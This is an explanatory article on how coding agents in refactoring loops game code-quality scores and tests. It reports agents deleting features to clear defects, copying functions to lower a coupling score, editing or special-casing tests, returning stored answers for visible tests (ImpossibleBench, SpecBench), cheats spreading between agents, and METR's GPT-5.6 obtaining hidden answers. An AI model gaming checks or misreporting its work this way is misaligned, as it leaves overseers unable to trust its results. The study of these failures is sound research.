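The largest model deleted the most when it worked alone. The defects were gone in 80% of its runs, but it had repaired them in only 45%. Sonnet's figures were 72% and 47%, so counting only the remaining defects would rank the largest model above Sonnet, even though Sonnet repaired defects in slightly more runs. Sonnet removed features about as often with an accurate list of violations as without one, until deletion also counted as a violation.

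With the deletion check on, the agents mostly rewrote the code properly, and the share of runs with a real repair rose. But the check only looks for missing or empty files. In eight Python runs, the agent kept the file but removed the new behaviour, a validator that checks incoming data. Removing the validator satisfied the rule about which parts of the program may depend on which others.

The study's conditions made deletion unusually attractive. The features were new, so little else depended on them, and the agents had no compiler or tests to show what they had broken. In an old codebase, deleting a file would probably cause many new errors at once.

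The study also gives a reason to use a checker. Wynter asked agents to review five further pull requests, which had no defects, and fix any problems. They edited the code in at least 64% of runs, and Fable deleted the feature in 5 of 25. When CodeAssure reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code unchanged every time. The instructions also differed, so the empty report may not explain the whole effect.

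But an agent that relies on a list of findings can miss errors the list omits. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, which left no findings but three broken calls. Without the list, it fixed all four calls every time.

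## Raising a score for code structure

A linter warning points to a particular line, but a program may be badly structured because of how its parts fit together, even when no single line is wrong. Tools that measure structure therefore often combine several quantities into one score, which an agent can try to raise. A loop that fixes warnings can stop when none are left, but a score can usually go a little higher, so the loop may continue after the useful work is done.

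### Coupling and composite scores

Coupling is the degree to which the parts of a program depend on each other. A TypeScript program consists of files called modules. To use a function from another module, a module imports it, and the other module has to export it. If twelve modules import the same date function, a careless change to that function can break all twelve. Import counts are a common measure of coupling because a tool can calculate them quickly.

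Coupling scores based on imports miss coupling between modules that don't import each other. For example, two modules may each contain a copy of the same tax calculation, and a programmer who corrects one copy has to know to correct the other.

Some tools instead build a score from code smells or from the size and complexity of the code. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, describe several. Microsoft's Maintainability Index gives each file up to 100 points. It is the larger of zero and

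(171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171,

where *L* is the number of lines, *C* is the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) and *V* is the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and operands in the code.

Suppose an agent cuts a file into two equal halves. *L* and *V* are then about half as large in each new file, so each file's score is higher by about

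(5.2 + 16.2) × ln 2 × 100/171 ≈ 8.7 points,

before any change in *C*. The gain is the same whether the agent cuts between two unrelated topics or through the middle of one.

SonarQube bases its maintainability rating on the estimated time to repair a file divided by the estimated time to write it, at 0.06 days per line. A ratio of up to 5% gets an A. A 100-line file has an estimated writing time of six days, so if it needs 0.4 days of repairs, its ratio is 6.7% and it gets a B. Adding 40 lines of clean but pointless code would lower the ratio to 4.8% and raise the rating to an A.

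### Copied functions in NanoClaw

One developer tested whether an agent could improve the structure of NanoClaw, a TypeScript project of about 8,000 lines. He used Crucible, an experiment platform that runs Claude in a loop. Claude edits the code, a script calculates a score, and Crucible keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it if the score falls. He didn't believe any number could capture good architecture, so he combined four rough measures.

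| Component | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 35% | average imports per module, and modules that import each other in a circle |
| File size | 25% | how similar the files are in length |
| Balance | 20% | whether each module imports about as many modules as import it |
| Exports | 20% | average number of exports per file |

The code also had to compile and pass all 219 tests. The developer deducted points for a few patterns he already distrusted, such as files under ten lines and functions over 100 lines.

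Five iterations raised NanoClaw's score from 24.3 to 49.7 out of roughly 100. Most of the gain came from the first, in which the agent split up four functions of more than 100 lines. It then removed unnecessary exports from 13 files, reduced coupling in two modules, deleted 127 lines of dead code and cut a configuration file's exports from 16 to 9. The developer read every change and thought he would have approved them all in a code review.

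In iteration 12, the agent began copying functions from one module into another so that it could delete the import. By iteration 19, one function existed in three files. The score reached 55.5, but the developer judged that the structure had been best after iteration 5.

Copying a function into a module that imported it could improve three of the four components at once. The module that received the copy had one fewer import. If many modules imported the original module and it imported few itself, losing an importer improved its balance between importers and imports. Once no other module imported the function, the original module no longer had to export it. These three components made up 75% of the score, and no component or penalty counted duplicated code.

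Deleting 127 lines of dead code had raised the score by only 0.17 points, while each iteration of copying functions raised it by between half a point and one and a half. A module with few imports is usually easier to change on its own, but copying a function only hides the dependency. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the agent changes the measure without affecting the goal.

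The developer went back to the code from iteration five and added a duplication detector. It compared all function bodies of at least five lines, ignoring comments, spacing and variable names, and deducted eight points for each extra copy. He also told the agent that duplication would greatly lower its score.

The agent stopped copying functions and instead copied interfaces and constants. Interfaces describe the fields an object must have. TypeScript treats two interfaces with the same fields as compatible, so the agent could write the same interface in several files instead of importing it. Constants take up one line each, which is below the detector's minimum. Over 36 iterations, the score rose from 49.7 to 58.1.

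The developer estimated that about half of this rise was real improvement. But he also thought the code's structure was best at iteration six of the second run, when the score was only about 50.2. Both judgments can be true only if the later duplication did enough damage to cancel out the later improvements.

He then added penalties for repeated interfaces and constants. The third run was unfinished when he wrote about it. In its early iterations, the agent was moving code between modules instead of copying it, and the gains were fractions of a point. But the new detector looks for constants with the same name and value, so it would still miss a renamed copy.

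The agent may not have set out to cheat. Crucible keeps changes that raise the score, so copying would have spread even if the agent first did it for some other reason. The same selection could explain why the agent moved on to interfaces, since Crucible no longer kept edits that triggered the new penalty.

The evidence is also one person's opinion of one codebase. He designed the score, ran the loop and judged the results himself. Other programmers might defend some of the copies, because repeating a one-line constant can be simpler than sharing it.

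### What CodeHealth predicts

Nobody had tested whether the NanoClaw score predicts anything about working with the code. CodeHealth, a score from the software company CodeScene, has been through several such tests. It uses a proprietary formula to rate each file from 1 to 10 based on its code smells. CodeScene detects 25 kinds of code smell in Java.

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) compared CodeHealth scores with defect reports and working times for 30,737 files in 39 commercial codebases. Files that scored below 4 had an average of 3.70 reported defects, compared with 0.25 for files in the healthy range, which then began at 8. Resolving an issue also took 124% longer on average in the low-scoring files.

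The differences are large, but only 350 files scored below 4. The defect figures are per file, and longer files have more room for defects. Tornhill and Borg also accept that many defects may lead to poor code, rather than the other way round. All the codebases belonged to CodeScene users, and Tornhill works for CodeScene.

The score also agrees fairly well with human judgement. Borg and colleagues used 304 Java files, each rated by at least three experts. CodeHealth matched the majority view on whether a file was maintainable better than the average expert did, while SonarQube's rating raised many false alarms. The experts disagreed substantially about 17% of the files in the original collection, so their majority view isn't a very reliable standard. Two of the three researchers worked for CodeScene.

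These studies compared files without changing them. None tested whether raising a file's score reduces its defects, which is what a team running a refactoring loop would want to know.

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, using three different language models, review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% lower use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The difference between a typical low-scoring pull request, at 2.8, and a typical healthy one, at 9.7, corresponds to about 22% to 35% lower token use.

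But the association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size. They think poor code is more expensive to review because its files are longer. If so, an agent that raises the score without shortening any files may not make reviews cheaper. They conclude that the case for refactoring depends on changing the files' structure and size, "not only the score".

### What agents change without a score

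Agents often refactor without any score to raise. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in open-source Java projects. The commits come from the AIDev collection, and OpenAI's Codex produced 89% of them. A detection tool found 51,412 refactorings in them. The commit message indicated refactoring in 26.1% of the commits.

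GPT-4.1-mini sorted these commits by stated purpose and put 52.5% under maintainability and 28.1% under readability. Only 1.1% were mainly about removing duplication, compared with 13.7% in an earlier study of human refactoring. Agents rarely seem to do this work, and the agent that copied functions around NanoClaw neglected it too.

The median change in design smells per commit was zero, and the median count was 77.5 both before and after. The average count fell by 6.6 because a small number of commits removed many smells.

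Some structural measures improved. When agents changed both a function's signature (its name, inputs and output) and its contents, the class they edited typically became about 15 lines shorter. However, the measurement covers only the edited class. If the agent moved those lines into a new class, the program as a whole didn't get shorter.

Renaming variables made up 7.6% of agents' refactorings and 3.3% of people's, but the overall mix was similar. Small edits within a function, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's.

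### The same agent with and without CodeHealth

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, tested what happens when a refactoring agent can consult a score. They had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice each, for 49,240 runs in total. People had written the programs in C++, Java and Python to solve programming-contest problems.

In the unguided run, the agent had to find maintainability problems by itself. In the guided run, it could call a CodeScene tool that lists the code smells in a file, with their location and severity, and gives the file's CodeHealth score. Its instructions in that run were to keep refactoring until the tool reported no more problems. Each program came with tests, but the agent could not access them, so it worked as it would on poorly tested code.

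Hagatulah and colleagues call a refactoring effective if it raises the program's CodeHealth score and the program still compiles and passes its tests. Each table cell shows the share of runs first without guidance, then with it. The last row is the difference between the rows for higher scores and effective refactorings.

| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
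| Tests passed | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| Effective refactoring | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |
| Higher score, broken program | 13.0% → 26.8% | 13.3% → 27.0% | 8.6% → 16.9% |

Guidance raised the share of runs with a higher score by 34 to 39 percentage points. It also raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 points but lowered the share that passed the tests by 2.3 to 8.6 points.

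Guidance also roughly doubled the share of runs that raised a program's score but broke the program. In Java, a third of the programs whose scores rose in guided runs no longer worked properly. A team that looked only at CodeHealth would count these as successes. The proportion was already 28% without guidance, so guidance mainly produced more higher-scoring programs, both working and broken.

The small drop of 2.3 points in C++ may not be due to the agent's editing. In 575 guided C++ runs (5.9%), the connection to the CodeScene tool failed before the agent had refactored anything, and the researchers counted these runs as failures. Their share of the runs is larger than the drop. In Java, the connection failed in fewer than 1% of runs, which explains little of the drop there.

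The guided runs used three to five times as many tokens as the unguided runs. Since more of them succeeded, the tokens used per effective refactoring rose less, by a factor of 1.7 in Python, 2.0 in C++ and 3.2 in Java.

### From renaming to splitting functions

Without guidance, the agent mostly renamed things, with variable renames making up 41% of its refactorings in Java and 57% in Python. Hagatulah and colleagues also see variable renames in the commits that Horikawa and colleagues studied, but there they accounted for only 7.6%. The agent in the experiment therefore made unusually superficial refactorings, which left more room for guidance to help.

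With guidance, method extraction, which turns part of a long function into its own function, became the most common operation in Java. Its share of refactorings rose from 6% to 45% in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python. Across the two languages, the total number of refactorings fell by slightly more than half, but the number of extractions roughly tripled, from about 11,000 to 35,000 in Java and from about 3,600 to 9,500 in Python.

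Extraction has a typical side effect. The new function often needs variables that belonged to the old one, and the simplest solution is to pass them all in. For example, an agent might take the shipping calculation out of a long checkout function:

```ts
function shippingCost(
  weight: number,
  country: string,
  express: boolean,
  total: number,
  discount: number
): number
```

CodeScene reports "Excess Arguments" when a function takes more than four inputs, so this extraction may clear the warning about a long function but creates an "Excess Arguments" warning. A programmer might instead pass a single "order" object that holds these values.

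The guided agent rarely managed this last step. The table gives the number of smells in the Java programs.

| Smell | Before | After, unguided | After, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of 70 lines or more | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Overly complex functions | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
| Deeply nested code | 5,635 | 4,883 | 2,410 |
| Excess Arguments | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Too many basic values as inputs | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |

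Excess Arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. But almost half of that increase also occurred without guidance, so the agent already tended to use too many arguments, and extracting more code made this tendency more visible.

This differs from the copying in NanoClaw because CodeHealth counts the smells that the agent added. The scores rose because the smells it removed outweighed them. Whether a maintainer would agree depends on whether they would weight the smells as CodeScene does. Some people may find one 80-line function easier to read than six short ones that pass five values to each other.

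### Poor code and the break-even point

Guidance helped most on files that were already in fairly good condition. To find out where it stopped helping, the researchers modelled the log-odds of an effective refactoring, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. If *H* is the file's initial CodeHealth score, guidance changes the log-odds in C++ by

−2.229 + 0.455*H*.

In the model, guidance makes no difference for a C++ file with a starting score of *H* = 2.229/0.455 ≈ 4.9. For a file that starts at 9, the model predicts an effective refactoring in 11.4% of unguided runs and 45.5% of guided ones. For a file that starts at 3, it predicts 53% without guidance and 32% with it. Guidance makes no difference at a score of 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python.

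Below these points, the guided agent still usually raised the score, but it broke the program more often. Splitting up a tangled function is riskier than renaming a few variables. The definition of success also favours small edits to poor code, because any increase in the score counts. Among refactorings below the C++ break-even point that preserved behaviour, the median gain was 3.29 points with guidance and 1.25 without. A team with good tests could discard the refactorings that broke the program, so it might still prefer guidance for its worst files.

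The estimates for poor code are rough because only 479 of the C++ programs, 237 of the Java programs and 10 of the Python programs started with a score below 6. The researchers warn against treating the break-even points as general thresholds.

### Agents that stopped short of a perfect score

The researchers also read the logs of seven sessions, five of them guided. In one, the agent rewrote a Java file several times but couldn't raise its score above 9.68. It then stopped, reasoning that the remaining code smell was inherent to the problem the program solved. In another, the agent failed three times to clear a warning about a search function. It concluded that the algorithm naturally had two separate parts and left the function alone.

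The instructions told the agent to continue until the tool found nothing more, so these decisions didn't strictly follow the task. They were probably sensible, since forcing a good algorithm into a different shape would only have improved the score. Seven logs are too few to tell how common this was. The agent had also run out of ideas that worked in both cases, and a more capable one might have found a way to clear the warnings, whether or not it made the code better.

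In a Python session, the first edit lowered the score from 8.95 to 7.83, and a second raised it to 9.24. Crucible discards changes that lower the score, so it would have discarded the first edit. Its rule can therefore block a good two-step refactoring and accept a bad one-step refactoring, such as copying a function.

### What the experiment leaves open

CodeHealth both guided the agent and measured its success, so the results show that an agent can raise CodeHealth. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for future experiments that guide the agent with one measure and judge it by another. They point out that an independent tool confirmed the shift to method extraction. That shows that the agent changed the structure of the code, but not that the new structure is easier to work with, because nobody asked programmers to modify the refactored programs.

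The experiment also can't separate the value of the score from that of outside feedback in general. The guided agent had different instructions, a new tool and a report after every attempt. A simple linter might have achieved part of the same effect.

The programs were single files averaging between 109 and 167 lines. The agent ran on one open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics card. A stronger model, or one with access to the tests, might break fewer programs and shift the break-even points. Borg, one of the three researchers, works for CodeScene, but the team has published its data and scripts.

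### When the score led to real improvements

In both cases, the clearest improvements came from splitting very long functions. The NanoClaw agent gained 20 of its first 25 points this way, and the guided agent in the experiment removed 96% of the long functions in the Java programs. Most programmers would recognise very long functions as a real fault, so the easiest way to raise the score was roughly what the team would have wanted.

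The copying in NanoClaw began after the agent had dealt with the obvious faults. Improving the remaining code was harder and earned few points, while copying a function was easy and earned more. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the score had been a reasonable guide while the codebase was messy and became a poor one as the codebase got cleaner. The developer's solution was to let the agent make a first pass and then choose the good changes by hand.

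CodeHealth seems better than the NanoClaw score in two ways: it counts duplication, and its tool lists the faults in each function instead of only giving a total. But the experiment couldn't show whether these differences would have prevented the copying, because each program was a single file and had no other module to copy a function into. CodeHealth's duplication check also covers only functions in the same file, so in a larger project, an agent guided by the same scores could copy a function into another file without CodeHealth recording it.

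The loops also applied different amounts of pressure. A guided run lasted about ten turns, and the agent could decide that a file was good enough. Crucible kept prompting for a higher score, for 36 iterations in the second run, although the developer thought the structure was best after six.

In the experiment, tests exposed thousands of refactorings that had raised the score but broken the program. But in NanoClaw, all 219 tests kept passing while the agent copied functions, because a copied function returns the same result as the original.

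## Passing the tests

Most refactoring loops rely on tests to show that a program's behaviour hasn't changed. Tests don't measure the program's structure, and they check its behaviour only for the inputs they cover. A loop that keeps changing the code until the tests pass makes passing them the target.

### What a test suite samples

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, it might check that an invoice dated 31 January 2027 with 30 days to pay is due on 2 March. A function that accepts any date in this century and any payment period of up to 90 days has about 3.3 million possible inputs, and a suite might try five of them. The comparison can also be loose. A test that only checks that the function returns some date will pass even if the function gives every invoice a due date in 1970.

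Suppose a change breaks 1% of inputs and the test suite checks 200 inputs picked at random. The chance that the suite misses the fault is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Programmers choose cases they expect to go wrong, so a real suite is probably better than random testing at catching mistakes its writers foresaw and worse at catching the rest.

The number of failing tests is a rough proxy for how much of the program is broken. A single fault can make forty tests fail, while the tests may miss many other faults entirely. The number also falls if an agent deletes a failing test, removes the feature it covers or writes a special case for the test's input.

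In a pure refactoring, all the tests usually pass before the agent starts. They become a target when a change makes some of them fail and the agent has to get them all passing again before the loop accepts its work.

How much a pass proves also depends on where the change came from. Let *p* be the share of proposed changes that are right and *f* the chance that a wrong change passes. If every right change passes, the share of passing changes that are right is

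*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose *f*, the share of wrong changes that pass the tests, is 13%. If a careful programmer gets 90% of changes right, more than 98% of the changes that pass are right. With the same test suite, if a program makes random edits and gets one in a thousand right, fewer than 1% of the changes that pass are right.

### GenProg and the missing features

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a system for automatic program repair, made many small changes to a faulty program, favored the versions that passed more tests and accepted a version that passed all of them. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs such as PHP and gzip.

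Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches (sets of changes) from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it repaired the defect.

| System | Accepted patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible but equivalent to deleting something |
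|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 defects.

Most of the patches GenProg accepted, 304 of 414, gave a wrong output for at least one input in the suite. GenProg accepted them because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts only checked that the program reported a normal exit, not that the image was correct. The PHP test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could break the script used to test it, and a crash could then count as a pass.

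The 110 plausible patches passed the tests, but 104 of them amounted to removing a line or block of code or making the program return or exit early. Often, only the test that exposed the fault used the faulty feature, so a patch could remove the feature and still pass every test. One patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to do ordinary decompression. Others removed safety checks that had been too strict in one case, which left the programs open to attack.

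Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Since a system that can't write new code did at least as well as GenProg, passing the tests evidently required very little new code.

Their judgement of the patches is easy to check, because for each plausible patch they considered incorrect, they provided a new test that the patch fails. When they repaired the scripts, added these tests and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests stopped the wrong patches but didn't lead to correct ones, possibly because GenProg's small changes could hardly ever produce a correct patch for these defects. For a team running a loop, no patch is still better than a wrong one, because the team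 then knows that somebody has to look at the problem.

Today's coding agents get far more changes right than GenProg did, so passing the tests is stronger evidence that their changes are correct. But Qi and colleagues' explanation still seems relevant. They argued that a thin test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but too weak for a system that only tries to pass the tests.

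### Thirty programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench*, published by Weco AI in May 2026, measures how far passing tests can overstate the quality of agents' work. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a suite of visible tests (59 on average). A second suite (93 tests on average) stays hidden until the agent has finished.

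The visible tests try one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and for each task a reference program passes both suites. The benchmark's main measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

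The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. They ran each agent in three kinds of outer loop. Linear, a Ralph-style loop, keeps revising a single version of the program. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE, which several of the same researchers developed, branches off from the best version so far.

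Most combinations of agent and loop scored close to 100% on the visible tests. In all three loops, Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but only about half of the held-out ones, a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points. No loop was reliably better than the others. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

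More search didn't close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. In the study's earlier version, agents had to speed up programs for graphics chips, and the gap between their success rates on the visible measure and in realistic use rose from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

Larger programs had larger gaps. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is 27 points and refers to the growth of the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rather than the growth of a typical gap. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

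The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines. If Claude Code's averages give all 30 tasks equal weight, its gap on the 21 larger tasks must have averaged at least 52 points.

### Gaming or unfinished work

The researchers interpret any positive gap as reward hacking. Their clearest example is from a task to write a C compiler. Codex produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers, so it passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE kept the fake because its visible score was higher, so the loop's selection rule did at least as much damage here as the agent.

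However, the researchers found on inspection that such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a joined table. The researchers say that this was not deliberate hacking, and a programmer who ran out of time could easily have written the same database. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that a positive gap reflects gaming.

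Harder held-out tests can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature works in 98% of the tests that use it, independently of the others. A test that combines four features would then pass about 92% of the time, which gives a gap of 6 points without any gaming. A gap of 45 points would require tests that combine about thirty features, so small, independent faults don't explain Claude Code's results. The connections between features must often have been missing. This could happen if the agent worked only towards the visible tests, or if it tried to build the whole program and failed.

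The researchers partly tested this by adding visible tests that combine features, which should improve the results of an agent that could do the work but had no reason to. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. On those tasks, the agents may not have been able to do what the tests required.

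A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision is another reason for doubt. Its developer used a large public suite of C programs and never optimised the compiler for *SpecBench*, so it can't have gamed the benchmark's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The public suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted anyone to fix this.

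The real gap may be larger because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the public suite, which the compiler already passed in full. Without them, its held-out score would fall from 83% to about 66%, and the gap would be about 31 points.

A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean the program works either, since a program that fails every test also has one. The gap is most informative when the visible score is high, as it was in most of these runs. A large gap then means that the visible tests were a poor guide to the finished program, whatever the agent was trying to do. What a team should do next depends on the cause, because hiding more tests won't help if the agent was unable to connect the features.

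The agents in *SpecBench* also built programs from scratch. In a refactoring, the features already work together, and an agent that rewrites them one by one could break a connection that no test covers.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

A benchmark can separate cheating from unfinished work by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of short programming problems and one of repairs to real open-source projects, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests expect different answers to the same question.

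The agent is instructed to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed. An agent that passes must have disobeyed, because incomplete work can't pass by accident. For the repair tasks, the researchers ensured this by removing any task whose altered tests accepted the original solution or unmodified code.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that behaved differently under test. Agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, perhaps because cheating on a hard task still requires some understanding of the code.

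The researchers also changed how the agents worked. All the results in the table are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Agents | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, repairs | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
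| Several attempts with feedback instead of one, repairs | average of all models | 33% → 38% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop, repairs | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop, repairs | o3 | 49% → 12% |

A strictly worded prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made little difference on repair tasks, which are closer to what a refactoring loop does. Giving the models an official way to give up worked much better for the OpenAI models but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A loop that retries until the tests pass doesn't give the agent that option. Feedback over several attempts did, however, raise the average pass rate on the unaltered repair tasks, which can be solved without cheating, from 80% to 83%.

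Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the unaltered tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their honest performance recovered, though they could still cheat in other ways.

These rates are weak evidence of how agents behave on ordinary tasks, where they can pass the tests by doing the work. But refactoring projects do contain tests that conflict with what the team wants. In the earlier invoice example, a test might require the message "something went wrong", so an agent that improves the error handling will fail it. The team has to decide which tests describe behaviour worth preserving, because a failing test doesn't show whether the behaviour it checks for is worth keeping.

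### Newer models and accepted cheats

The models tested in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt against hacking. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, it gives 45% and 37.5%. Anthropic used its own tasks, so these rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's.

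In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in the style of *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test, and told them not to cheat. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. When their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams without that sentence or any earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

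Such a sentence could easily appear in the prompt for a refactoring loop, since it only describes how the loop works. Agents seem to have taken it as permission to cheat, although it doesn't give any.

Examples had an even stronger effect. When agents could see a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not stop all agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat influences agents partly by showing that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them a method when every honest solution in the record has failed, and a rejected cheat still shows them the method.

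This is a reason to keep failed attempts out of what a loop gives its agents. An agent would presumably also copy a merged shortcut as readily as one of HumanLayer's golden patterns.

Starting each task in a fresh session may limit the spread of cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

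The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This shows that a current model can encounter a bad test without gaming it. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

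### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

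| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

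Each way of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

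METR (2026) said in a January post that the same suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had measured how long people take on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models in software work.

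## Migrating to another language or framework

Tests of the old behaviour can show whether a migration preserved that behaviour, but not whether it brought the benefits the team wanted, such as protection from crashes or access to security fixes. HumanLayer's move to Effect is a small example, and the table lists three larger kinds of migration.

| Migration | What the loop counts | What the team wants | Cheapest way to satisfy the count |
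|---|---|---|---|
| C to Rust | "unsafe" code | no memory errors | remove the label and keep the risk |
| Whole program ported by agents | compiler errors, then failing tests | the same program with fewer crashes and leaks | replace difficult functions with empty ones |
| Java 8 to Java 17 | projects that build and pass their tests | current, secure libraries | change the Java version and keep the old libraries |

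### Why researchers count "unsafe" code

A C program reads and writes memory through pointers, which are memory addresses, and the language doesn't check what is at an address. A program can therefore write past the end of a list or keep using memory it has already freed. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, attribute up to 70% of severe security vulnerabilities to such errors.

Rust's compiler rejects code that could make these mistakes. A programmer who needs an operation that the compiler can't verify puts it in a block labelled "unsafe" and takes responsibility for it. Code in the block can do a few extra things, such as follow a raw pointer (a C-style address) or call a function that is itself labelled unsafe, but all the other compiler checks stay on.

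If neither a program nor its libraries contain unsafe code, the compiler has ruled out memory-safety errors. A count of unsafe blocks above zero is harder to interpret. One faulty block can corrupt memory used anywhere in the program, so halving the number of blocks needn't halve the risk.

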